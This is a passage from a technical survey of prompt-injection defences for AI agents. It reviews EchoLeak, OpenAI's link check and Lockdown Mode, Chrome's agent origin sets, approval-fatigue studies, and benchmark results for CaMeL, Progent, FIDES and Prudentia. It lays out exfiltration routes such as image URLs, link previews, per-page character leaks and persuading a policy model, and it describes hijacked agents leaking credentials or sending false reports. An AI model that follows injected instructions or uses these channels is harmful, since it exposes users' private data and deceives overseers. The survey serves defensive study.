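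- The agent answered people who shouldn't have been able to use it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing connections.
- It could read passwords or access keys in plain text.

The testers found secrets in code repositories, command histories, configuration files and environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program. Developers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. That is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent with a command line can print them.

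Good egress controls made the testers' work slower and less reliable, because they couldn't open a direct connection to the machine and had to do everything by persuading the agent. They could still often get credentials through the chat by leading the agent in small steps until it displayed secrets from its own environment. No network rule would have stopped this, since the agent was answering the person it was talking to. For an agent that anyone in a company can message, deciding who may use it is therefore also an egress control.

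NVIDIA recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, keeping long-lived secrets inaccessible to the agent, and issuing short-lived tokens when a task needs them. The most common safeguard it encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a second model.

### Package installs

Coding agents often need to install packages, which are software that other people publish. Installing a package can run code from it, so NVIDIA treats a command such as `npm install` as equivalent to arbitrary code execution when an attacker can influence the command. A model that reviews commands tends to approve such commands because developers run them all the time.

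In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the environment has network access during a setup phase, when it installs the packages the developer has specified. The agent then works offline unless the developer chooses otherwise. Setup secrets are removed before the agent starts, so an attacker who hijacks it can't reach them or, by default, the network. The drawback is that an offline agent can't download another package if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one.

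OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the settings a developer can use to control Codex's internet access. The developer can list permitted domains, use a ready-made list of sites that supply common packages, and limit the types of request. The strictest limit allows requests that retrieve data and blocks those meant to submit it, such as POST. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a request for a web page can still carry data in its URL.

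The ready-made list may be too permissive. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* claims that the list leaves several ways for data to get out, and that attacks researchers have demonstrated through them still work. PromptArmor sells security services, but its claim fits what happened with Cowork, since the sites on such a list can be used for more than downloading.

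### Messages and comments

An agent that sorts bug reports has to post somewhere, so its operator can't simply disconnect it. GitHub's Agentic Workflows instead limit the agent to read-only tools, which prevents it from posting directly. To add a comment or open an issue, the agent records a request, and a separate job with limited permissions checks the request and either carries it out or rejects it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists this principle as "stage and vet all writes".

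GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes code that checks a request's format, the number of actions, and whether an allowlist permits them. The code also removes potentially malicious patterns from the text. These controls can stop a flood of comments or a post in the wrong place, and can remove text that looks like a password. But they can miss a paragraph from a private repository, because it doesn't look like a secret. In the leak that Noma Security found, the data left in an ordinary comment, which the workflow was allowed to post.

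Links in messages can also leak data. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram often fetch a linked page to show a preview. If an injection makes the agent write a link with private data in its address, the app sends that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram. Switching off previews prevents the leak where the app allows it. Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice that programs posting to Slack can do so for each message.

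### EchoLeak

The best-known leak through an automatically loaded image is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs describes its discovery in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image without anyone clicking on it.

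Microsoft had three defences in the way:

| Defence | Type | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | A model's judgment | The email was worded as instructions to its human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images | Deterministic | The code missed some valid ways of writing them |
| Allowlist of sites for images | Deterministic, enforced by the browser | Some approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request |

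The browser enforced its allowlist correctly. It contacted an approved Microsoft server, and that server passed the data on to the attacker's. The checks on tool calls described in earlier sections might not have stopped this leak, because displaying an answer isn't a tool call. The Cowork leak half a year later resulted from the same mistake, with a file upload in place of an image.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's official severity as 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Ravia adds that administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

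### OpenAI's check on links

A list of trusted sites is a weak defence for an assistant that browses the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link that starts on an approved site can end on the attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

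OpenAI checks the complete address instead. Its crawler, a program that collects public web pages, builds an index without access to anyone's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image by itself, code looks for that exact address in the index. ChatGPT loads the address if it is there; otherwise, the agent has to try something else or the user sees a warning. An address that an injection builds from the user's private data won't be in the index, because it didn't exist when the crawler visited the site.

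The lookup is deterministic and doesn't rely on a model to classify the site. After a warning, the outcome depends on the user. OpenAI limits its claim to data leaking through the address itself, and says the check doesn't make the page's content trustworthy.

OpenAI acknowledges a gap even in that claim, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. If an attacker has a large website with many indexed pages, an injection can assign a letter or digit to each page. Each visit then reveals one character, although the address passes the check. This is an implicit flow, like the status page in an earlier section, but it leaks data faster. Eight visits would reveal an eight-character password, while leaking it one bit at a time would take 64 choices. With thousands of pages, one visit could stand for a whole word. Embrace The Red suggests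 stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated letters harder to send.

The check also has to cover every part of the product. Embrace The Red reports that an earlier version of the protection was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the current version also covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

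### Lockdown Mode

Users who need more certainty can turn on Lockdown Mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode closes most of the channels instead of checking what passes through them. ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages saved by OpenAI, so an attacker's server never receives a request. The mode also switches off Deep Research, the agent mode and file downloads, and blocks code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in its answers.

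These restrictions are deterministic. No model decides whether to apply them, so an injection can't bypass them by manipulating a model. Willison welcomes this but observes that offering such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

The main gap is in connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* leaves the choice of apps to the administrator. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure that only trusted people can see the result. This is close to the permitted-flow rule, except that a person applies it once for each app, whereas software could apply it to each message. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

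OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model through a saved page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. It also says it can't guarantee that no data will leave.

### Which sites Chrome's agent may use

Web browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site reading a page from another. But a browser agent working with several sites can read private data on one and type it into a form on the next.

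*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google defence called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. An agent asked to buy the ingredients for a recipe might be allowed to read the recipe site and use the grocery shop's site. If hijacked, it couldn't open the user's email or send data to a site outside the second set.

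Chrome can enforce the sets with ordinary code, but a model chooses what goes into them by judging whether each site is relevant to the task. The model doesn't see the content of web pages, which protects it from direct injection, though it can still make mistakes. Two other controls are fully deterministic. Code restricts model-written addresses to known public ones, much as OpenAI's check does, and Chrome must ask the user before visiting any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask.

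The first version was simpler than the design, and tracked only the sites on which the agent could both read and act. This may explain what Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) report in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas, a malicious page could display another site's page in a frame and get the agent to copy text from it into the attacker's form. They didn't carry out the full attack on Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet, but found that it would be possible on all three if an injection succeeded. The attack needs a sensitive site that allows other pages to display it in a frame.

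Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access to pages and had stronger security, but their agents could also do less.

Even the complete design wouldn't stop an attacker on a site that the task needs. If a malicious review on the grocery shop's site hijacked the agent, the agent could still post the user's private data as another review, because it is allowed to type on that site.

### Damage inside the workspace, and messages to the right people

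Egress controls don't protect the files an agent is supposed to change. Anthropic acknowledges that a hijacked Cowork agent could damage anything in the folder the user selected, though the agent can't reach the rest of the disk. Forbidding deletion helps only partly, since overwriting a document can be just as bad. Backups and version history would let a user who notices the damage recover the files.

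An injection can also cause damage after the agent has finished working. Suppose an injection leads a coding agent to add a few lines to a build script. The agent has no network connection, so nothing leaves while it works. The next day, a developer runs the script on a computer that has a network connection and the company's passwords, which the added lines could send out. The sandbox only limited where the agent's own commands ran, so someone still has to review the changes before they leave the workspace.

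An egress control also can't detect false information sent to a legitimate recipient. Suppose a hijacked agent emails the finance department a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. The address is on the approved list, the message contains nothing confidential, and it would be routine if it were true. Code can compare the account number with the company's records if they are available, but otherwise a person has to check the claim before anyone pays.

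## Human approval of refused calls, and the cost in completed tasks

Most of the systems described so far can ask a person to approve an action when ordinary code can't. This lets the agent complete tasks that the code would otherwise block, but it makes security depend on the person's attention. It also complicates comparisons of utility, because an agent completes more tasks if someone is there to approve its calls.

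### After a refusal

When a check refuses a call, the software can end the task, report the refusal to the agent so it can try another way, or ask a person whether to allow the call.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a combination of all three. When the auto mode classifier blocks a call, the software tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If no user is present, the run ends.

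Retries matter because even rare mistaken refusals add up over a long task. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a test on Anthropic's own traffic. At that rate, if every refusal ended the task and mistakes were independent, about 55% of harmless tasks with 200 checked calls would fail. With retries, a mistaken refusal usually adds one extra attempt.

The same arrangement works with a deterministic check. Repeating a forbidden call never helps the attacker there, but a hijacked agent can use its retries to look for a tool that the rules don't cover, so a limit on refusals is still useful.

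### Why frequent prompts weaken the safeguard

Claude Code originally required approval for every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that within weeks some had stopped reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. A sandbox, which lets commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within its limits, cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

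A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence about how carefully they check. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they did examine some requests critically. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt whose text had changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

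Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even the early rate is low, so reducing the number of prompts would not have made these testers a dependable safeguard.

Prompts also lead people to turn off the safeguard. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security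 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts to approve a single command, the most common kind in products, show the user the least information.

Another study suggests that fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

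One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The second group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the first. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when prompted about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't show that fewer prompts cause carelessness. It also didn't include any actions that came from an attacker.

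### Comparing agents with the same number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier papers exaggerated how much deterministic checks reduce task completion. Those papers counted a task as failed if the defended agent needed an approval to finish it, but compared that agent with an undefended one that could make any call, as if a person had approved everything. Many real products do ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, runs read-only tools automatically and asks before using others.

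Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that count approvals. For task *i*, let *v*ᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person's decision. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total over completed tasks:

HITL load = sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks.

The task completion rate with at most *k* approvals is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

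TCR@0 allows no approvals, and TCR@∞ allows any number.

Suppose two agents attempt the same four tasks. The undefended agent asks for human approval before every consequential action, and the defended agent asks only when a label check fails.

| Task | Completed by both? | Approvals, undefended | Approvals, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| List today's appointments | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tell a colleague that a meeting has moved | Yes | 1 | 0 |
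| Do three jobs listed in an outside email | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Book a hotel | No | 5 | 5 |

The failed booking doesn't count towards the load, which gives these results:

| Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| HITL load | 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |
| TCR@0 | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| TCR@1 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| TCR@3 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| TCR@∞ | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

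The older method subtracts the defended agent's 50% from the undefended agent's 75%, giving a loss of 25 points. The defended agent does better when neither agent may ask, and the two do equally well when both may ask freely.

The pattern was the same on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. Without approvals, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 24.3%. Unlimited approvals raised these figures to 64.3% and 62.5%, so FIDES without approvals was about 12 points below the undefended agent with unlimited approvals.

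This comparison is fair for an operator who would otherwise require approvals. An operator who accepts the risk of attack could run the undefended agent without approval prompts and get its full completion rate. For that operator, protection lowers the completion rate by 12 points.

The load also has to be read together with the completion rate, because it excludes failed tasks. If the defended agent in the example had failed the third task, its load would have fallen from three to zero, which would look like an improvement. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a person would probably stop an agent that was making no progress. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls that the check refused.

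### How Prudentia reduces the number of questions

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, has access to each tool's policy and the label of its own context, so it can make the calls that need a trusted context before it opens any untrusted text. When it has to open untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse that text. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted, and Prudentia can make later calls that need a trusted context without asking again.

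Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring one consequential call. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email replaces those ten approvals with one decision. In the toy example, endorsing the list of three jobs would reduce the defended agent's load from three to one and raise TCR@1 from 50% to 75%.

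Prudentia is instructed to request endorsement only if it expects to make more than one call that needs approval afterwards. For a single call, endorsement and approval each take one decision, and if no such call follows, there is no need to ask the user. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without requesting endorsement, because it only had to show the user an answer. The run required no approvals, but an injection could still have made the agent display a false link.

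Prudentia can't ask for similar blanket permission to share private data, so the user has to approve each call. Kolluri and colleagues left this option out because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues ran each agent on AgentDojo five times without attacks and counted every approval or endorsement it would have needed. The table gives the average counts.

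| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undefended | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Undefended | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Undefended | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
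| GPT-5 | Undefended | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The paper's main claims are that, without approvals, Prudentia completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and that it needs up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. The 9% is in percentage points and comes from o3-mini, while the factor of 1.9 comes from o4-mini. The gains with GPT-5 are larger, at almost 16 points and a factor of 5.7. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without approvals as the undefended agent did with unlimited ones.

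GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES, completing fewer tasks without approvals and needing three times as many approvals overall. Even with unlimited approvals, GPT-4o completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks with FIDES than with no defense, so the choice of comparison doesn't explain every loss.

Adding label checks to the undefended o3-mini agent, without improving its planning, cut its approval load from 48.2 to 32.4 and left its completion rate unchanged. The load fell because the user no longer had to approve calls that the checks could clear.

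Because of the extra planning, Prudentia cost about four to six US cents per task with GPT-4o, 1.9 to 2.5 times as much as FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this cost.

### Results on WASP

The web-browsing benchmark WASP has 21 attacker goals, 12 on its imitation GitLab site and nine on its imitation Reddit. Each goal appears in two forms, with the malicious instructions either on the page or in the address of a link there that the agent is told to click. Pairing each form with two harmless user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, gives 84 cases.

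Kolluri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. They required a trusted context for clicking, typing and opening an address, but not for scrolling or hovering. The undefended agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per case, depending on the site and the model, while Prudentia needed none.

That zero follows from the choice of tasks, both of which are data-independent. FIDES did about as well. An agent with label checks but no variables would have needed approval for every consequential action, because it read the whole page.

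### When the user makes the wrong decision

Both measures are based on the assumption that people decide correctly. In the runs without attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would approve every call that fails a check. For their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, they assume that the user would reject any call caused by an injection. The experiment with Claude Code testers gives good reason to doubt that users would do so. Only TCR@0 describes protection that doesn't depend on the user's judgment.

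The measures also give every decision equal weight, although approving a message to a colleague may take seconds and endorsing a long email properly means reading all of it.

One objection to endorsement is that the attacker can deceive the user instead of the model. Suppose the attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list, asking the agent to send the latest bank statement to an outside accountant. A user who skims the email and endorses it approves this item along with the others. If the agent asked about each call separately, the user would at least see a question naming the bank statement and the recipient, though after ten approvals they might approve it without reading.

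A mistaken endorsement can remove both kinds of protection. Kolluri and colleagues apply the either-or rule to tools that send data, so a call in a trusted context can go ahead without a permitted flow. After the endorsement, the bank statement can go to someone who had no right to see it. Always requiring a permitted flow for the most sensitive data would prevent this, as it would with pasted prompts.

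*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were easily deceived through a compromised agent. Hidden text makes the problem worse, as it does for GitHub's emoji endorsements. An endorsement dialog should therefore show exactly the text the model will read.

Some designs limit what an endorsement can do. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, endorsing data has no effect if untrusted data led the program to that step, so an injection can't endorse its own text. The rule doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the user to endorse it. *APPA* (2026) avoids this kind of endorsement. Each approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged. The user would then have to approve the eleventh item separately, but also each of the other ten. Endorsement seems best for short texts that a user can read in full, and separate approval for payments and disclosures.

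### Showing where data came from and who would receive it

Kolluri and colleagues reply that code determines when to ask, so an injection can't make the agent skip the question. They leave the dialog's design to future work but suggest showing the labels and the data's origin, which the attacker can't alter. As in Microsoft's policy for Teams messages, the dialog can also list the people who would gain access. For example, before Alex's agent sent Marco the sales figures, the dialog could show that the reply draws on Priya's email, which Marco wasn't allowed to read.

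*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

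Each volunteer used one of four dialogs and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
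| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the study doesn't separate the effect of showing the data's origin from that of repeating the user's instruction. It's unclear whether linking the steps adds anything to a full log, because the margin of error includes no effect. Linking didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where users approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either dialog.

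Even with the best dialog, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in ordinary use, where attacks are rare and people have less reason to be suspicious.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind the dialog without people, letting it block calls by itself. A Llama-based agent then carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But the monitor also blocked calls when it lacked the records to judge them, and with incomplete records the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain calls to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing, but haven't tested how well people would judge them.

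## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the low attack success rates for deterministic checks come from tests with AgentDojo's standard attack, which predates the checks, so they show only that the checks stop that attack. Narisetty and colleagues point out that detectors also had near-zero rates against fixed attacks, and that those rates rose when Nasr and colleagues let the attacker study each defence first.

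*MetaPI* (2026) describes an attack in which a comment in a source file leads a coding agent to copy a file of system accounts. The attack worked on an undefended agent and failed against CaMeL. But it also failed against MELON and Data Sentinel, two detectors that adaptive attackers have beaten, so its failure is weak evidence that any of the three defences works.

Tests with fixed attacks can miss large differences between defences. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares two monitors that inspect the arguments of each tool call, one with simple code and one with more careful code. Fixed attacks on a Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded 21% of the time against the simple monitor and 22% against the careful one, so the two looked equally good. In a simulation, an attacker who kept varying the arguments over up to 25 attempts beat the simple monitor in 85% of cases and the careful one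 in 31%. The simulation replaced the language model with an assumed rate of obedience but ran the monitors' real code.

### What an attacker can adapt

Rewording an injection can get it past a classifier. Against a deterministic check, rewording affects only whether the model proposes the attacker's call, which must still pass the check. The attacker therefore needs one of these:

- *A permitted route.* The attacker reaches the goal using only calls that the policy allows.
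- *A wrong label or policy.* The attacker gets text into a source that the system trusts, or persuades a model that writes the policy to loosen it.
- *A person's approval.* The attacker makes a harmful request look routine to whoever approves it.
- *A gap in the code.* The attacker finds an argument that the check and the tool interpret differently, or a side channel that the check doesn't cover.

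Narisetty and colleagues propose that testers try all of these against each defence, with full knowledge of its policy. Their experiment covers only the attempt to loosen a policy.

### Attacks confined to permitted actions

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a system that enforces a policy while the model generates its output. If the policy is sound, attackers can't cause a forbidden action even if they know the policy, but they can still influence which permitted actions the agent takes. The harm they can do this way depends on how narrow the policy is.

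*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* measures this with 13 tasks and 12 tools, some of which change configurations or set the operating values of industrial equipment. Its four monitors range from a list of permitted tools to a combination of task-specific permissions and a rule about confidential data. The second column of the table shows how many of 33 working attack variants each monitor would let through. The last two columns come from the simulation with a fully compromised model, the harshest case in the paper's threat model.

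| Monitor | Variants let through, of 33 | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, compromised model | Severe harm, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools only | 27 | 67% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 21% | 92% | 62% |
| Careful argument checks | 6 | 22% | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 | 8% | 23% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's call in 84% of the 156 attack runs, and 12 attacks succeeded. All 12 were on one task, in which the user wanted a report on a pressure reading and the injection made the agent falsely report that the pressure was normal. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 attack runs, so every attack on that task succeeded.

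Twelve tasks were safe from these attacks and one was completely exposed, so an average of 8% means something different here than it does for a detector. The attacker's estimated success rate was still 8% after ten attempts. With spotlighting, the estimated rate rose from 44% on the first attempt to 60% after ten.

The paper rates the remaining harm as low, averaging 0.69 out of 10 for the compromised model. But it scores harm by tool, so any unauthorised file write gets a 3. A false pressure reading could do much more damage if an operator relied on it, and the paper advises operators to adjust the settings in such cases.

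The same kind of failure appears in *The LLMbda Calculus*, whose agent, Randori, withstood all but two of 1,296 attacked runs in AgentDojo's banking suite. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori, which was able to endorse untrusted text, endorsed the file. Without that ability, it blocked the attack but couldn't complete the task even when the file was genuine.

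*APEX* (2026) notes that an attack can satisfy every written rule by using a value from an authorised source as a permitted argument to a permitted action. An attacker can also spread the harm over several calls that are each acceptable alone, as with the six payments of £400. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and have no general way to express rules about a whole run.

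### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published an adaptive test of Progent in June 2026. They ran AgentDojo on a single server with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. The same model wrote and updated Progent's policies, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o for this. Progent's settings allowed policy updates that add permissions.

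The evaluation used the first eight user tasks in each of the banking, Slack and workspace suites, paired with every injection task. It excluded the travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops there. Everything was run three times under three conditions: AgentDojo's standard attack with no defence, the same attack against Progent, and an adaptive attack against Progent.

The adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the policy. It presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step that the task required, to try to get the model to add permission for it.

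| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent, standard attack | Utility, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
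| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth of its original rate, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. The standard attack had a success rate of 4.2% and the adaptive attack 2.6%, a difference too small to mean much. The standard attack succeeded 17 times in 480 runs and the adaptive attack 13 times. The adaptive attack did better than the standard one on banking and worse on Slack.

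The adaptive attack probably did poorly in part because it had to persuade two models at once. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent's designers had measured similar success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own attacks on the policy model, using GPT-4o.

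The workspace suite adds nothing to the security comparison. Many of its tasks only require the agent to read and summarise, and the small model did not follow the injections even with no defence. Progent did, however, cut utility on this suite by about half. Overall, it reduced utility under attack by 18 percentage points and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Progent's designers had reported almost no loss of utility, so much of the loss here may be due to a weak policy-writing model.

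Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one defence on one weak model with one attack template, and that nobody has peer reviewed the results. They didn't try attacks that use the model's internal calculations, or attacks that use only permitted tools. LaunchSafe builds security products on this kind of defence, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

### AgentDyn's open-ended tasks

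A fixed set of user tasks can flatter a defence too. If an agent can plan every task in advance, a defence can block everything outside the plan at little cost. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. (Costa and colleagues, using a different definition, counted 20 tasks that depend on the data.)

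AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life suites, and 560 attack cases. Tasks take seven steps on average and the agent has 33 tools, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence that blocks or ignores all outside instructions will therefore fail to complete the user's task.

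Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT. Like a fixed-plan design, DRIFT starts by having a model plan the tool calls and set limits on their data before the agent reads anything. If the agent later departs from the plan, a model judges whether to allow the change. DRIFT also checks for instructions that conflict with the user's task. It is therefore partly a detector, and its verdicts are not fully deterministic.

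The table gives utility without an attack.

| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL failed every task because it fixes its plan in advance. Its scores of zero are therefore not evidence of security, since an agent that completes nothing is also useless to an attacker. Progent's policy model often chose the wrong permissions from the larger set of tools, and the errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best but still failed a large share of the tasks. Three of AgentDyn's researchers also helped design DRIFT.

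The test used fixed attacks. Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones have probably learned to resist the standard attack. They also told the agent to finish without asking the user, so the results don't show how many more tasks it would have completed if a person could approve its actions.

### AutoDojo's generated attacks

Ma and colleagues tested four such defences with AutoDojo, whose attacker adapts to a defence without being told which one it faces. They used 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. Each table cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack first, followed by the rate for the generated attacks.

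| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 52.4% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 8.7% | 1.8% → 1.5% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 34.7% | 1.5% → 3.6% | 3.9% → 9.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% → 16.5% | 2.8% → 4.6% | 1.3% → 2.8% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 0.5% | 0.3% → 1.5% | 0.3% → 0.5% |

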